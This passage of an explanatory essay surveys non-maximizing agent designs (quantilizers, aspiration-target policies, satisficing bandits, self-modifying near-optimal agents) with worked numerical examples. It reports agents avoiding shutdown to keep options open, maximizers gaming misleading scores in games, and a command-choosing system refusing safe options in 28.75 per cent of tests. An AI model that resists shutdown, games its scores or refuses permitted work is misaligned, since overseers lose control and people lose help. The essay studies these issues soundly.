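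A quantilizer is meant to limit the damage when the utility function leaves out something important. Suppose one in every 1,000 trading plans in the base distribution would crash a market and do $1 million of damage that the utility function doesn't count, and that these plans also have the highest expected profit. An agent that imitates the base distribution does $1,000 of damage on average. A maximizer chooses a disastrous plan every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one 1 time in 100, so its expected damage is $10,000, ten times that of the base distribution.

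This is an instance of Taylor's general guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the main step of the proof, which is that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, where D(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. An action inside the top fraction q has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and an action below it has Q(a) = 0. An action on the borderline gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q.

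Suppose each action has a hidden, nonnegative cost c(a). The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. By the inequality, this is at most the sum of D(a)c(a)/q, which is the base distribution's expected cost divided by q. Taylor also showed that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of all strategies that respect the same limit on each action's probability.

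### Quantilizing the number-naming problem

A quantilizer can name a number even though no number is best. Suppose the base distribution is the earlier coin-toss lottery, which names n with probability 1/2^n and averages 2. The numbers from 4 upwards have a total probability of 1/8, so a quantilizer with q = 1/8 picks among them, naming 4 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time, and so on. Its average is 5. In general, a quantilizer with q = 1/2^k names a number above k and averages k + 2.

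The agent now has a well-defined way to choose, but its designer cannot pick a best q, because halving q always raises the agent's average by 1. That average is 12 when q is 1/1,024 and 22 when q is about one in a million. Setting q is another way to choose how large a number to name, much like setting an aspiration level.

There can be a best q if actions have hidden costs. Suppose that naming numbers might do some harm that the utility function leaves out, and that this harm averages 0.01 under the base distribution. With q = 1/2^k, the designer is then guaranteed an average of at least k + 2 − 0.01 × 2^k. This guarantee is 7.36 when k is 6, 7.72 when k is 7 and 7.44 when k is 8, so the best q is 1/128. But in the original problem, naming a large number has no drawback, so the hidden cost is zero and there is no best q.

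The base distribution matters as much as q. If it assigns each number n probability 1/(n(n + 1)), large numbers are common enough that the average number the quantilizer chooses is infinite for every q. The quantilizer can still choose, because it only has to rank individual numbers, not lotteries over them. But it does have to rank its actions, so quantilizing can't help a universal agent of the kind de Blanc studied, for which the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

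In the waiting problem, a quantilizer that chooses a whole plan will not wait forever as long as the base distribution assigns zero probability to doing so. If the base distribution acts at step t with probability 1/2^t, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 acts at step 4 or later and receives about 0.79 on average.

A quantilizer can do much worse if it chooses one step at a time. Suppose the base distribution waits half the time at each step, and the quantilizer expects to act at the next step if it waits now. It then ranks waiting above acting, so for any q up to 1/2, the top fraction q consists entirely of waiting. If it expects the same at every step, it waits forever and gets nothing.

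The guarantee limiting expected harm also weakens over repeated choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a harmful action ten times as likely as under the base distribution. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the agent quantilizes each choice separately, the disaster can become 1,000 times as likely. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

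### When the guarantee applies

Carey examined how the guarantee depends on what the utility function leaves out. The designer's true goal is the sum of the utility function and a hidden part, and Carey assumes that the hidden losses in human demonstrations are small on average. If there is a limit on how good the hidden part can be, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either maximizing the utility function or imitating the demonstrations gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

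Unlimited hidden gains are a problem because they can conceal losses. People's actions might do great harm in some cases and great good in others, yet look acceptable on average. A quantilizer that selects the high-scoring actions may then keep the harmful ones and discard the beneficial ones.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, so the maximizer parked it on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning, so the maximizer made it fall over. In the third, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which it wasn't supposed to do, and the maximizer trapped the ball there.

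The quantilizers came closer than the maximizers to what the designer wanted in all three games. But they did substantially better than plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited sample of human play and could copy it only approximately, which the theory doesn't account for. The results support not maximizing a misleading score, but they give much weaker support for quantilizing instead of imitating.

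### A maximizer with a few bits

Critics object that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a maximizer that can transmit only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is three bits when q is 1/8. Suppose we draw eight actions from the base distribution and let a maximizer choose the best one. It needs only three bits to tell us its choice, and there is about a two in three chance that this action is in the top eighth of the base distribution.

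In the number-naming problem, the best of eight draws averages about 4.4, slightly less than the quantilizer's 5. The limit on expected harm is the same, because drawing eight times makes any action at most eight times as likely to be chosen. Someone who doubts that we could control a powerful AI by limiting the length of its messages should therefore have similar doubts about quantilizers.

The objection is strongest when the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions. A dangerous strategy with a short description is then fairly probable, and a quantilizer with a small q may choose it. A base distribution modelled on human behaviour might give the same strategy almost no probability. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on its base distribution as well as q.

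A quantilizer gives up some performance by not maximizing. With q at one in a million, it does about as well as a person would on the best of a million attempts. That is impressive for a task people sometimes do well by luck, but not for one that requires a long series of steps no person would think of. Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that the loss of performance was too large.

### Keeping the total inside a target range

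*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes another design, in which the user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals for the agent to aim for. For example, someone who wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each can specify the acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and euros. If only one quantity matters, the set is an interval, such as 4 to 6.

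When the goal concerns a single quantity, the agent starts with two reference policies, one with a low expected total of that quantity and one with a high expected total. At each state, the two policies' expected totals are the ends of a range, and the agent can achieve any expected total in that range by mixing the policies. The agent carries a target from step to step and keeps it within the current range.

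Suppose the target is an expected total of 5. One action can lead to any expected total from 0 to 3, and another to any from 6 to 10. The agent can take the first action with probability 1/3 and then aim for 3, or take the second with probability 2/3 and then aim for 6, which gives an expected total of 5.

Suppose the agent takes an action that leads to one of two equally likely states. The range is 0 to 4 in one and 0 to 12 in the other, so the range for the action is the average, 0 to 8. The target of 5 is five eighths of the way up that range, and the agent aims for the same position in whichever state it reaches. Its new target is 2.5 in the first state or 7.5 in the second, which average 5. If the target is an interval, the agent moves the whole interval in this way and shrinks it if it no longer fits.

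Dima and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent never returns to a state it has left. Under these assumptions, some policy attains the highest possible total and can serve as the upper reference. In the waiting problem, no policy attains the ceiling of 1, but an agent with any target below 1 can use a policy worth more than its target as the upper reference. For example, an agent aiming for 0.9 can use "act at step 100", which is worth 0.99.

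The lack of a last step is a more serious problem. An agent aiming for 0.5 could get it by acting at step 2. But it could also wait, because 0.5 is still achievable from step 3, for example by acting there with probability 3/4 and otherwise never acting. The target remains achievable at every later step too, so the agent could wait forever and receive 0. This can't happen in a finite problem, because the agent eventually reaches a last step, where it has to earn whatever remains of its target. To use the method in the waiting problem, the agent needs a deadline or a complete plan fixed at the start.

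In the number-naming problem, if a user asks for an expected payoff between 900 and 1,100, the agent can sensibly name 1,000. Having endless options causes no difficulty because the user has said how much is enough. But a target for the average also permits strange gambles, such as naming 1 with probability 0.999 and 999,001 with probability 0.001, which also averages 1,000. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent with a target range usually has many ways to meet it, and they propose using this freedom to favour more cautious actions.

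### Learning which options are good enough

The agents discussed so far know what their options are worth. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and learns from the results. It must balance exploring options it knows little about against exploiting the one that looks best. Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025) observe in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* that industrial developers often care more about reaching a target than about finding the optimum, which takes extensive exploration.

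Some agents designed not to maximize build on a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. For each option, the agent takes the average payoff so far, subtracts the aspiration level, and multiplies the result by the option's share of past trials. It then chooses the option with the highest score.

Suppose the agent has tried option A 80 times, with an average payoff of 0.5, and option B 20 times, with an average of 0.4. If the aspiration level is 0.6, A scores 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04, so the agent tries B. If the level is 0.45, A scores 0.04 and B scores −0.01, so the agent stays with A. The agent therefore keeps exploring until it finds an option whose average payoff meets the aspiration level, then settles on it.

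*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) both examine what an agent should do when its aspirations are too high. Shinriki and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the agent's choices fall short of always choosing the best option. If the agent's aspiration level lies between the average payoffs of the best and second-best options, only the best option meets it, and earlier work showed that total regret then stays finite however long the agent plays.

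If the level is too high, the agent never stops exploring. Each time it chooses an option, it adds the payoff minus the level to that option's score, before dividing by the total number of trials. If every option's average payoff is below the level, the chosen option's score tends to fall until another option has a higher one. Suppose one option yields 1 with probability 0.8, another yields 1 with probability 0.2, and the level is 1. The scores balance when the agent has chosen the first option four times as often as the second. It therefore keeps choosing the worse option about one time in five, and its regret grows by about 120 for every 1,000 choices.

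Shinriki and colleagues found this steady growth in 1,000 simulations with eight options and a level of 1. Regret was much lower when the rule reduced the level in response to observed payoffs, although the proof of finite regret doesn't cover that version. A small error in the level does less harm. With a level of 0.81 in the example above, the agent would choose the worse option only about one time in 62.

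The right level is harder to identify when there are infinitely many options and none is best. If the options pay 1 with probability 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the level can't be set between the best and second-best options, because neither exists. Infinitely many options have an expected payoff that reaches any given level below 1, but none reaches 1. The agent therefore needs a level below 1, but the theory gives no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.999.

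Hegelich and colleagues built a system that uses a small language model to choose among commands proposed for another system. It sets a separate required level for each goal, such as speed or security. If an option meets every level, the system can raise the level for its most urgent goal by one step. If no option does, it lowers the level for a goal its operator has marked as less important. Each goal also has a floor, and if every option falls below a floor, the system refuses them all. The scale is finite, so the system can't keep raising the levels forever, as an agent in the number-naming problem could.

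In tests, the system refused all 80 sets of commands in which every option was destructive. A simpler model with an added option to refuse did equally well, so the floors weren't necessary for these cases. They were useful when the operator changed the priorities or floors, because the simpler model didn't adjust to those changes. But in another set of tests, which rewarded choosing a safe command, the system with floors refused to choose in 28.75 per cent of cases.

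### Near-optimal agents that can modify themselves

An agent that accepts a plan within ε of the ceiling loses very little by following it, but may lose far more if it can rewrite its own program. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that discount the future and can change themselves at any time. Earlier work had shown that this ability is harmless for a perfect optimizer, which has no reason to adopt a worse way of choosing. An ε-optimizer may adopt one if the expected loss is small enough.

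Discounting gives distant losses little weight. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a loss of 1.5 units 500 steps from now counts as only about 0.01 today. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 could change itself into one that will do 1.5 units worse after 500 steps. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent tolerates a loss of ε, its worst possible loss after t steps, measured from that time onwards, is ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could still have gained.

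If ε is 0.01, the agent could lose everything in a little over 900 steps when γ is 0.99, and in fewer than 70 when γ is 0.9. Steeper discounting gave the waiting problem an earlier best date, but here it allows faster deterioration.

By contrast, the possible loss from mistaken knowledge is bounded. If a perfect optimizer's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.99, its loss never exceeds about 2 units out of a possible 100, however long it runs. The ε-optimizer's possible loss starts below that limit but exceeds it after about 530 steps.

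These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can step in to correct it, and they don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this badly. Their result still counts against settling for a near-optimal plan. In their setting, a developer could in principle avoid the danger by building a perfect optimizer. That is impossible when no optimal plan exists, so the developer has to restrict self-modification or find a stricter standard than requiring the loss to look small at the start.

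### Satisficers, maximizers and power

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that calling an agent a satisficer leaves most of its behaviour undetermined. An agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 1,000 may choose one that barely qualifies or one worth a trillion. It may also turn itself into a maximizer, or build one, since that can be a very effective way to reach 1,000.

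MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid building a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. The proof of the cost guarantee shows that if the base distribution builds a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. In the number-naming problem, building a maximizer wouldn't help a satisficer, because the maximizer would have no best number to name.

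A related worry is that agents with very different goals would all try to gain power, for instance by avoiding being switched off. Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many environments, optimal policies for most goals tend to keep more options open. Their theorems didn't apply to agents that have no optimal policy or don't follow one. Turner later extended the argument to other ways of choosing, including forms of satisficing and quantilizing. The extended argument depends on whether changing an agent's goal would redirect its behaviour, which can be true even if the agent doesn't maximize.

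Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it choose among three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different utilities to the four outcomes, and a maximizer stays on in 18 of them, or three quarters, because one of the other three outcomes is best. A satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes above its threshold also stays on three quarters of the time on average, because each outcome is equally likely to be above the threshold.

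A quantilizer may stay on less often than a maximizer. One example is a quantilizer whose base distribution assigns probability 0.7 to shutting down and 0.1 to each of the other outcomes. With q = 0.5, it stays on 30 per cent of the time on average, the same as under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the best outcome always fills the top tenth of the distribution, so the quantilizer stays on as often as the maximizer.
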